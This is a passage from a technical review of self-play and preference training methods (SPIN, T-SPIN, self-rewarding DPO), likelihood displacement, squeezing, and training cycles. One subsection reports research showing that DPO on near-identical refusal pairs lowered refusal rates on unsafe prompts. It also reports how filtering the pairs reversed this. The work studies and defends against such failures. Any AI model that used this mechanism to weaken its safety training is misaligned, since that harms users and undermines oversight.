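| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 47.53 | 48.06 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 48.25 | 48.46 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 47.78 | 48.69 |
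| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 47.26 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round on both models. Its advantage on Mistral is large, with gains of more than 8 points each in grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), truthfulness and instruction following (IFEval). On Zephyr, SPACE and SPIN were only 0.2 points apart in round 3, and most of the final difference comes from SPIN's later decline.

The Mistral results are hard to explain if good negatives caused the trouble. Mistral was a base model without instruction training, and its answers were often poor. For example, it answered the question about Liam Payne with a numbered list of four song titles. Yet SPIN gained only 0.09 points in the first round, when the model's answers contrasted most with the human ones, while SPACE gained 1.76. *SPACE* also reports that SPIN lowered the probability of the human answers relative to the checkpoint in the first round,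 while SPACE raised it, a difference that could matter more.

SPIN's declines also come largely from individual tests. Its Mistral average fell by 0.72 points from round 3 to round 4, and three quarters of that decline came from GSM8K, where the score dropped from 40.3% to 34.9%. That drop is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, but it could reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

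*SPACE* also tested self-play versions of two other preference losses, IPO and SimPO, which, like SPIN, depend on the difference between the two answers. The IPO version stayed within 0.3 points of the starting score on Mistral. The SimPO version ended at 49.36, its highest average, but only because its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, jumped from 30.0% to 39.4% in the last round. Its other scores barely moved, so the jump may be a misprint.

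### Comparing with the first model's answers

T-SPIN takes a different approach. Before training starts, the initial model writes an answer $y_0$ to every prompt, and these answers stay in the training data throughout. The loss is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\gamma\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

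The first term trains the model to prefer the human answer $y$ to the latest checkpoint's answer $y'$. The second, the history term, trains it to prefer $y'$ to the initial model's answer $y_0$. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, except in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model and $\gamma=0$. They reason that the history term still provides a contrast once the latest answers are as good as the human ones.

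T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so training directly compares the probabilities that govern what the model writes. As a side effect, margins no longer start at zero, and training concentrates on pairs in which the model assigns its own answer the higher probability. If the human answer has a log-probability of −200 and the generated one −230, the first term of the loss gives that pair almost no weight. If the numbers are reversed, the weight is close to one.

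The other side effect is that SPIN no longer guarantees that a model matching the human answers will stay matched. Suppose humans choose answer A 80% of the time and B the other 20%, and the model already does the same. Pairs with A as the positive and B as the negative are exactly as common as the reverse, so by symmetry the first term is lowest when the model gives both answers equal probability. Minimizing this term pulls the model's probability of A from 80% towards 50%. SPIN normally prevents this by using the reference model to compare each answer's probability with its previous value. The history term does not restore the guarantee, because it keeps pushing the model away from its initial answers even when the model has nothing left to learn from the human ones.

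T-SPIN still did well in practice. The table shows averages over a slightly different set of ten benchmarks, so its figures are not comparable with those for SPACE.

| Round | SPIN, Zephyr | T-SPIN without history term, Zephyr | T-SPIN, Zephyr | SPIN, Mistral | T-SPIN, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 | 42.51 | 42.51 |
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 | 42.60 | 42.71 |
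| 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 | 42.52 | 43.32 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 | 42.30 | 43.56 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 | 41.30 | 44.90 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 | 42.32 | 45.02 |

With 50,000 human answers, T-SPIN overtook SFT on 200,000, which scored 42.01 on Zephyr and 44.17 on Mistral.

The version without the history term is the most useful comparison because it shows what happens when nothing replaces the fading contrast. Its score fell by 0.3 points in round 2, recovered, and then levelled off without collapsing. By the end, the history term had added 1.68 points, almost half of that from IFEval.

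The timing does not quite fit the explanation, however. If the term mainly replaced a signal that had vanished, its benefit should be small at first and grow as the model improves. Instead, the benefit was largest in round 2, at 3.1 points, then dropped to 1.2 and rose to 1.7. The initial model's answers seem useful as additional negatives even while the human answers still clearly differ from the model's.

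### How strong is the evidence against SPIN?

These two sets of results do not come from independent groups, since six of the seven people who wrote *SPACE* also wrote *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, according to the conference record. The tables in both papers give single scores, with no repeated runs or error bars.

The two papers' SPIN baselines on Zephyr give a rough idea of the uncertainty. In round 3, their scores on all eight shared benchmarks agree to the second decimal place, which suggests that the papers share a run. By round 5, the scores differ considerably, with IFEval at 11.75% in *SPACE* and 22.88% in the T-SPIN paper, and the averages over the eight benchmarks are 1.05 points apart. The papers treat SPIN's decline on Zephyr between rounds 3 and 5 as a sign of instability, but that decline is smaller than the gap between their averages, at 0.99 points in one paper and 0.52 in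 the other.

Neither baseline appears to reproduce SPIN fully, because neither seems to reuse the previous round's answers as negatives. The T-SPIN paper specifies 50,000 generated answers per round, whereas Chen and colleagues used 100,000 from the second round on. *SPACE* describes only answers from the latest model. The omission matters because older answers preserve some contrast with the human answers even when the newest ones are just as good. T-SPIN's history term serves much the same purpose. However, Theorem 5.2 does not cover the older answers, so they could also push a model past its target.

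The original SPIN run on Zephyr improved through its fourth round, while both later baselines got worse in theirs. Keeping the older answers may explain the difference, but the studies used different benchmarks and other training details may differ. A fair test would compare SPIN with and without the older answers at several values of $\lambda$, repeating each run a few times.

### When the model writes both answers

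Self-rewarding training has no fixed target, so a shrinking contrast between positives and negatives cannot mean that the model has reached one. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this contrast in Llama 3.1 8B by having GPT-4o-mini score the positives and negatives from each of four rounds. By the last round, the average gap between their scores had shrunk ninefold. The model's last-layer representations of the two answers had also become more similar. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety that often follows preference training.

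They support the measurements with a bound on the DPO gradient. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the representations of the positive and the negative, then

$$\big\|\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big\|\le C\,\|h^+-h^-\|$$

As the representations converge, the two gradients should cancel and learning should stop. The proof applies the mean value theorem along the line between $h^+$ and $h^-$, which requires a smooth, one-to-one correspondence between texts and representations, although text is made of discrete tokens. The proof also treats that correspondence as fixed, although it depends on the parameters being trained. $C$ can differ from pair to pair, so the bound forces the gradient towards zero only if $C$ stays limited. The theorem therefore does not establish that training will collapse, though it is reasonable to expect similar answers to have similar gradients.

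Similarity between the answers does not by itself remove the preference signal either. If a judge consistently picks the best and worst of seven samples, the KL divergence between the two selected distributions is 14.7 nats, by the same calculation that gave 5.5 for four samples. This figure does not depend on how good the answers are or how close their scores are. The signal disappears when the differences between answers become smaller than the judge's errors, because the labels are then nearly random.

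In the experiments, ordinary self-rewarding training slowed down but did not collapse. The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose takes negatives from the past and positives from a temporary "future" model. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial SFT model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the positive, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the negative.
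3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model scores one of these above the existing positive, it becomes the new positive.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the next model.

Each round of this method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%) by number of DPO runs. The SFT model started at 5.96%.

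| DPO runs | Ordinary self-rewarding | Past negatives only | Past negatives and future positives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.99 | 11.61 | – |
| 2 | 15.71 | 19.69 | 19.07 |
| 3 | 17.08 | 27.20 | – |
| 4 | 19.69 | 29.06 | 29.44 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the old negatives. For the same number of DPO runs, adding future positives made almost no difference to the raw win rate, though it raised the final length-controlled rate, which corrects for a bias towards long answers, from 25.7% to 27.9%. The first row is a check, because the current and initial models are the same in the first round and "past" answers only double the number of candidates for the negative. The scores are close in that round, and the benefit appears once the two models differ.

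This seems to contradict the evidence that models learn more from harder negatives, because an improved model should easily recognise its old mistakes. But each round resets the margins, so old answers regain their full weight. They may also differ more clearly in quality from the accepted answers. Geng and colleagues found such a difference useful even when both answers were worse than those of the model being trained. A clearer difference also makes the model's own judgments more reliable.

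The benefit varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method reached 35.9%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary self-rewarding training. On Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 33.7% and 32.9%, and the ordinary method's win rate was still rising in the fourth round. The 70B model gained the least of the five models tested, though it should have gained the most if better models suffered more from negatives that are too good.

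The paper also includes an independent test of SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B. Its win rates over four rounds were 5.28%, 4.72%, 4.72% and 6.83%, so only the last was better than the SFT model's 5.96%. Average answer length went from 1,712 characters to 1,150, then to 1,705 and 1,404. More than one group has therefore seen SPIN progress unevenly. But a vanishing gradient should leave the model unchanged, so swings of this size are hard to explain that way.

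Another way to increase the contrast is to help the model write a better positive. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, tried this with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4V compared the model's first answer with a reference answer and wrote a short hint about the mistake, such as a reminder to check an object's colour. The model then answered again with the hint in its prompt. The new answer became the positive and the first one the negative. Zhao and Li measured an average KL divergence of 0.293 between the two answers, compared with 0.172 for pairs written without hints.

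On the AMBER benchmark, 34.7% of the original 7-billion-parameter model's responses contained invented content. Training with hints reduced this to 10.5%, and the same training without hints reduced it to 14.5%. The hints clearly helped, but most of the improvement occurred without them, even though the pairs were supposedly weak. Some of that improvement may come from another term in the loss, which directly raises the probability of the reference answers.

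## Where the probability goes when an answer is pushed down

A pair's margin can grow while the positive loses probability. SPIN made the human answers less probable in its first round on Mistral 7B. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training lowers the positive's log-probability from −200 to −212 and the negative's from −210 to −236. The margin is then $0.1\times(26-12)=1.4$, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.22. The loss would be the same if the positive's log-probability had risen by 7 and the negative's had fallen by 7. Yet the model is now about 160,000 times less likely to write the answer it was supposed to learn. Since both answers in the pair lost probability and all probabilities sum to one, other answers must have gained.

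In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the positive's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the positive, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They suspect that most displacement in general-purpose training is benign, because DPO often improves chat models.

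### One step on four answers

A model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of $\log p_y$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1-p_y$ for the option $y$ itself and $-p_i$ for every other option. A step of size one that lowers $\log p_y$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y=-(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=+p_i\quad(i\neq y)$$

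Each of the other options gains in proportion to its probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows how one such step changes the probabilities of four answers, depending on which one is the negative.

| Answer | Before | Negative is D | Negative is B | Negative is A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.809 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.110 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
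| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

When D is the negative, its probability can fall by at most 0.01, but A's rises by 0.083. Nearly all of that increase comes from B and C, which nobody rejected. When A is the negative, its probability falls by 0.161 and the probabilities of all three other answers rise.

For small steps there is a simple rule. The log-probability of an answer $i$ other than the negative changes in proportion to

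$$p_i+p_y-\sum_j p_j^2$$

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.458. With D as the negative, an answer needs a probability above 0.448 to gain, and only A has that. The sum of squares is also the average probability of an answer drawn from the model, so for a self-generated negative, $p_y$ equals the sum on average and the two terms cancel. For a negative that the model would almost never write, $p_y$ is close to zero, so another answer needs a probability above nearly the full sum of squares to gain.

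This makes self-generated negatives safer on average, but not in every case. The model writes something other than A in 40% of its samples. When it writes B, pushing B down raises the probability of A to 0.809 and lowers the probabilities of both C and D. Over many fresh samples these effects cancel, as they do at the start of a SPIN round.

A language model applies the softmax at each token, so where the probability goes depends on how likely each of the negative's tokens is in context. A sampled answer of 300 tokens with a log-probability of −200 has a typical token probability (the geometric mean) of 0.51. Text by another author usually contains more tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability.

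### Squeezing in trained models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this pattern the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier with fixed input features, they proved that the rejected class always loses probability and that the most probable of the remaining classes always gains. If the distribution is sharply peaked, every class except that most probable one loses. Pretrained language models usually produce peaked distributions, because only a few tokens make sense at most points in a text.

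They then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from existing preference datasets and tracked the log-probabilities of many other texts, including paraphrases of both answers and replies to unrelated questions. Almost everything they tracked became less probable, including the accepted answers. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most probable token at every position in each accepted answer. The total for these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised training on the accepted answers had raised those answers' log-probability by less, from −130 to −90.

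Squeezing moves probability to the token that was already most likely, which may not belong to a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after long preference training. The effect was also stronger after more SFT, which makes the model's distribution more peaked before DPO begins.

Their remedy was to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the accepted ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be improbable when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge.

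### When a stored negative becomes unsafe

The remedy works by making rejected answers from other sources resemble the model's own. But the model's own answers are probable only when it writes them, and training keeps using the same stored text as the model changes.

Suppose the model in the four-answer example wrote A, and training pushes A down three times. A's probability falls to 0.439, then 0.234, then 0.074. The first two steps raise C from 0.090 to 0.112, but the third lowers it to 0.085 and raises B to 0.833. By the small-step rule, pushing down a negative starts to lower the probabilities of the least likely answers when the negative's own probability falls below the average probability of the model's current samples. How many training steps that takes depends on the learning rate and on how often similar answers appear among the negatives.

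Two features of the loss make this worse. First, the push on the negative's logit has size $1-p_y$, which grows from 0.4 to 0.99 as the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.01. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, see this as the root of DPO's instability, because the push weakens as an answer's probability rises and strengthens as it falls. Second, DPO's weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is meant to counteract this, acts late. If only the negative moves and $\beta=0.1$, its log-probability has to fall by 20 before the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12, which makes the model nearly 500 million times less likely to write it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise traces squeezing to easy negatives whose gradient the weight reduces but does not remove.

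The weight helps even less when two answers are almost identical, as they often are in mathematics. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a correct and an incorrect solution differ in one digit. The model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the correct digit and 0.05 to the incorrect one, so the log-probabilities differ by 2.8. (The paper gives 1.2 because it uses base-10 logarithms.) If the reference model assigns both digits the same probability, the margin at $\beta=0.1$ is only 0.28 and the weight is still 0.43, although the model already separates the two digits well.

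Sampling new answers during training can correct some of the damage. If squeezing has made a bad answer more probable, the model will write it more often, and a judge can then reject it. A dataset collected before training can't provide this correction, because the bad answer never appears in it. The correction also depends on the judge recognizing that the answer is bad. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing could have worse consequences in self-rewarding training and repeated DPO, where each round can amplify the model's existing biases.

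### When the two answers are alike

The squeezing calculation leaves out the upward push on the positive answer. If both answers are single tokens and training can adjust each logit freely, the positive answer's logit rises by 1, the negative answer's falls by 1, and the others stay the same, so the positive answer's probability must rise. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the upward push can offset the squeezing, but leave the interaction of the two pushes to later work. In a real model, however, all the logits depend on shared parameters, and Razin and colleagues show that this is enough to make the positive answer's probability fall.

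A toy model with three possible replies shows how training can make the preferred reply less likely. Let the logits be $2h$ for "No", $3h$ for "Never" and $-2h$ for "Yes", where $h$ is a single adjustable number that roughly represents how negative the reply should be. The model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their logits is $2h-3h=-h$, so training can increase it only by lowering $h$. As $h$ goes from 1 to −1, the odds of "No" against "Never" improve more than sevenfold, but the probability of "No" drops from 0.27 to 0.02 and that of "Yes" rises from under 0.01 to 0.98. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and in this model the change that favours "No" over "Never" favours "Yes" even more.

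Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models, even though these have thousands of such directions. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". These figures are averages of the largest fall over ten prompts. Researchers had previously attributed such falls to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples, but none of these applies to training on one prompt with one-token answers.

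For longer answers, the theory uses hidden embeddings. A hidden embedding is the vector that a model computes from the text so far and converts into logits for the next token. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over all positions of the positive, and $H^-$ the same for the negative. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. If $H^+=(3,4)$ and $H^-=(4,-3)$, the two are perpendicular and the score is −25. If $H^-=(6,8)$, the score is $50-25=+25$. A high score predicts that the positive will lose probability. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely trainable and sets a number of coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models tested, so the score is an approximation.

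The CHES score, which measures how similar the two answers in a preference pair are, predicted well how much probability the preferred answer would lose in training. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the inner product of their final embeddings, did not predict the losses.

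The score also depends on length. Over 99% of the inner products between Llama 3 8B's embeddings for different answers were positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. Pairs whose rejected answer is longer than the accepted one therefore tend to score high.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues next tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained them to refuse more:

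1. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should decline.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals beat non-refusals.
3. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one.
4. DPO ran on 85% of the prompts, and the rest served as a test set.

Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and usefulness does not explain the drop.

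In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training pushed down one refusal in favour of another that was nearly the same, much as it did with "No" and "Never", and some of the probability went to compliance. Choosing the winner of such pairs at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also made refusals less common.

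These self-generated negatives were probable at the start of training, so the softmax example would suggest that they were fairly safe. By contrast, DPO on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which many other models wrote and people labelled, caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. The self-generated answers may have gone stale during training, since the models wrote them only once. But the comparison suggests that in this case the similarity between the preferred and rejected answers mattered more than the probability of the rejected one. A model's own samples tend to be both probable and similar to each other, which makes displacement from improbable negatives less likely but displacement from similar answers more likely.

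Filtering the pairs by a length-normalised CHES score solved the problem. After training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, both models refused more often than before. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but when more were kept, refusals fell again. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Where a judge can clearly tell the two apart, simply requiring one of each might achieve much of the same effect.

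This advice is hard to reconcile with the evidence for difficult negatives. Di and colleagues cite work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A near miss can have a high CHES score, so the pairs that help a model learn the finest distinctions may also displace the most probability. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested an extreme case, DPO against copies with two swapped tokens, and it ruined a model.

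### Limiting the push on the negative

Several methods keep difficult pairs and change the loss instead. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the negative's influence once the model has made it improbable. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate $g$, so that the margin becomes

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-g\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big)$$

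where $s$ is the geometric mean of the negative's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at $s=0.2$, one half at $s=0.1$ and 0.08 at $s=0.05$. A fresh sample with a typical token probability of 0.51 would therefore receive the full push until its tokens had become several times less likely. The gate also keeps the positive's gradient larger for longer, because a negative that has already fallen far no longer inflates the margin. A second version bases $s$ on the negative's least likely tokens and uses a lower threshold.

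The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the Anthropic-HH preference dataset. Cal-DPO and IPO are existing losses that aim for fixed targets instead of an ever larger margin.

| Method | Positive | Negative | Unrelated answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
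| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

During plain DPO, the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85, matching the pattern Ren and Sutherland described. Their remedy, SFT on both answers, reduced the damage to unrelated answers here but did not help the preferred answers. With the gate, the preferred answers gained probability instead of losing it, although Cal-DPO achieved nearly the same result without a gate.

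The size of the problem varied widely. On the same dataset, the positives lost 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, even though the models are the same size. With the gate, positives gained in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that the answers themselves improved is weaker. Two GPT judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts.

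Bounded-DPO, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the negative. It replaces the negative's probability $p_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ with a mixture,

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=\lambda\,p_\theta(y^-\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the one in SPIN. Even if the model never writes the negative, the mixture stays at or above $(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, lowering the negative can add at most $0.1\log 2\approx0.07$ to the margin, and any further increase has to come from the positive.

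This gives a guarantee that DPO lacks. The margin starts at zero, and if the loss on a pair never rises, the margin never becomes negative. So

$$\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\;\ge\;\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\;\ge\;1-\lambda$$

and at $\lambda=0.5$ the positive keeps at least half of its original probability. For comparison, a fall of 11.90 in log-probability means a factor of nearly 150,000. The proof covers a single pair. In a large dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee does not extend to those.

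A simpler and older remedy is to add an SFT term, $-\alpha\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This raises the positive's probability directly, but Cho and colleagues point out that the SFT term can easily dominate. The combined loss pushes the positive up with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})+\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the SFT part is 20 times as strong as the DPO part at the start, and it does not shrink as the margin grows. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the SFT term drove the positives' probability towards one and moved the model far from the reference, while the model trained with Bounded-DPO stayed close to it. Few developers would train for that long, so the test exaggerates the difference.

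On IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 25.3 after DPO, 26.0 with the SFT term and 27.2 with Bounded-DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7, 73.5 and 74.3. The three methods rank in the same order for both models, but each score comes from one run on 541 prompts, where chance can move a result by about two points. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals further. None of these changes controls which other answers gain probability, so a model could keep the probability of the preferred answers intact while moving probability from harmless alternatives to harmful ones.

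Mao and colleagues train without pairs. Their loss pushes down hardest on a rejected token when its probability equals the reference model's, and the push weakens in proportion as the probability falls. For a token that starts at 0.2, the push is 0.8, and it falls to 0.08 once the probability reaches 0.02. An ordinary log-probability loss would push with 0.98 at that point. Models trained this way did about as well as DPO on chat benchmarks and lost less of their reasoning ability.

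### Learning from mistakes alone

Pushing answers down is not always harmful, even when a model is trained only on its own mistakes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found large improvements from such training in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker marked the final results. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct solutions, and another only lowered the probability of incorrect ones.

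The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set. Pass@k is the percentage of problems the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts, so a high score at $k=256$ requires the model to keep a variety of approaches. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses both kinds of solution.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
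| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Lowering the probability of mistakes gave nearly the full gain in single-attempt performance and did not reduce performance with 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues explain that the probability removed from a mistake moves to other options in proportion to their existing probabilities, which preserves the model's existing knowledge. The same softmax rule produces squeezing, but the outcome differs because of which answers training pushes down and how far.

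All the negatives were fresh samples from the model, and new ones soon replaced them. The training loss also has a clip that stops the push on a token once its probability has fallen more than 20% below its value at sampling. Training is therefore unlikely to keep pushing on a negative that has already become improbable, whereas DPO's weight hardly changes until a whole answer has become millions of times less likely. The probabilities of tokens that the model is almost certain about, such as ordinary grammar, also barely change, because the push on a token with probability 0.99 is only 0.01.

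The contrast between the two versions is more puzzling than the paper suggests, because the two objectives are the same when averaged over all possible solutions. The probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions sum to one, so lowering the total for one kind raises the total for the other by the same amount. The difference must come from training on a limited number of samples and from details such as the clip. Raising the probability of correct samples favours the few correct solutions the model happened to write, while lowering the probability of incorrect samples spreads the freed probability over unseen solutions, right or wrong.

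The setting was also favourable. Both models already knew much mathematics, so the alternatives to a mistake were often correct. Unlike a judge of refusals, the checker seldom has to choose between two similar answers. Penalising a whole solution still penalises any sound steps in it. A thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), proposes a score for detecting harmful token updates before training applies them, even when all the samples are fresh.

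Training on mistakes alone began to make the models worse after several hundred steps. Zhu and colleagues found that adding correct solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented this, and the resulting model scored 76.6% with one attempt and 96.7% with 256 attempts.

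## When the opponent keeps changing: cycles, overshooting and forgetting

Fresh negatives stop training from endlessly lowering the probability of answers the model no longer writes, but they also change the training objective from round to round. Small enough gradient steps always lower a fixed loss, so training on one cannot return to a point it has left. This no longer holds when the negatives depend on the model, because a round can lower its own loss and still undo what an earlier round achieved.

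### Precedents for circling

An update rule gives a direction of change for every setting of the parameters. If that direction is the gradient of some function, the rate at which parameter $b$ affects the update of $a$ must equal the rate at which $a$ affects the update of $b$. A rule that moves $(a,b)$ in the direction $(-b,a)$ is not the gradient of any function, because these two rates are −1 and +1. Starting at (1, 0), the parameters move towards (0, 1), then towards (−1, 0), and so on around a circle.

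For restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer models of binary data, the simplest version of contrastive divergence (CD-1) also has an update that is not the gradient of any function. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) showed this in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*. They also constructed a regularisation function (an extra term in the training objective) that makes CD cycle forever. They call this function counterintuitive, so the result shows that cycling is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

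Persistent contrastive divergence, which keeps its sampling chains running between updates, tends to overshoot instead. Tieleman and Hinton (2009), in *Using Fast Weights to Improve Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, showed that with many chains its updates follow the downhill gradient of

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\theta)-\text{KL}(R\,\|\,Q_\theta)$$

where $P$ is the data distribution, $Q_\theta$ the model, and $R$ the distribution of the chains' current states. The first term pulls the model towards the data, and the second pushes it away from wherever the chains are. Suppose 30% of the data but 50% of the chains lie in one mode. If the model can adjust the mode's log-score freely, the gradient for it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, even if the model's own probability for the mode has already dropped to 0.1. The score keeps falling until enough chains leave, and by then it is too low for them to return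 soon.

Overshooting is useful for these models because it drives chains out of modes where they would otherwise get stuck. Tieleman and Hinton used this by adding a second set of parameters that learn quickly, decay by a twentieth at every update, and affect only the chains. On handwritten digits, this reached the same performance about four times as fast on average. A language model needs no chain, so it has the drawbacks of overshooting without this benefit. Up to a constant and the factor $\lambda$, the expression above is also the SPIN loss with a linear $\ell$ and the checkpoint's stored answers as $R$.

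Generative adversarial networks circle even in a game with two parameters. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) place all the data at the point 0. The generator always outputs the number $\theta$, and the discriminator, the network that tells real from generated, gives an output $x$ the score $\psi x$. The discriminator tries to increase $f(\psi\theta)$ and the generator to decrease it, where $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$. With infinitely small steps, the parameters change at the rates

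$$\dot\theta=-f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

so $\theta\dot\theta+\psi\dot\psi=0$, and the distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) never changes. When the generator reaches the data at $\theta=0$, the discriminator's slope $\psi$ is at its steepest and drives the generator out the other side. With steps of finite size, simultaneous updates spiral outwards at any learning rate. Alternating updates settled into stable cycles in the experiments.

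A penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the discriminator's slope changes the sum to $-\gamma\psi^2$, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. Mescheder and colleagues proved that such penalties, or noise added to the data and the samples, restore convergence near the equilibrium. Their counterexample requires data confined to a thin region, such as a single point. Earlier work had proved that small enough steps converge when the distributions are smoother.

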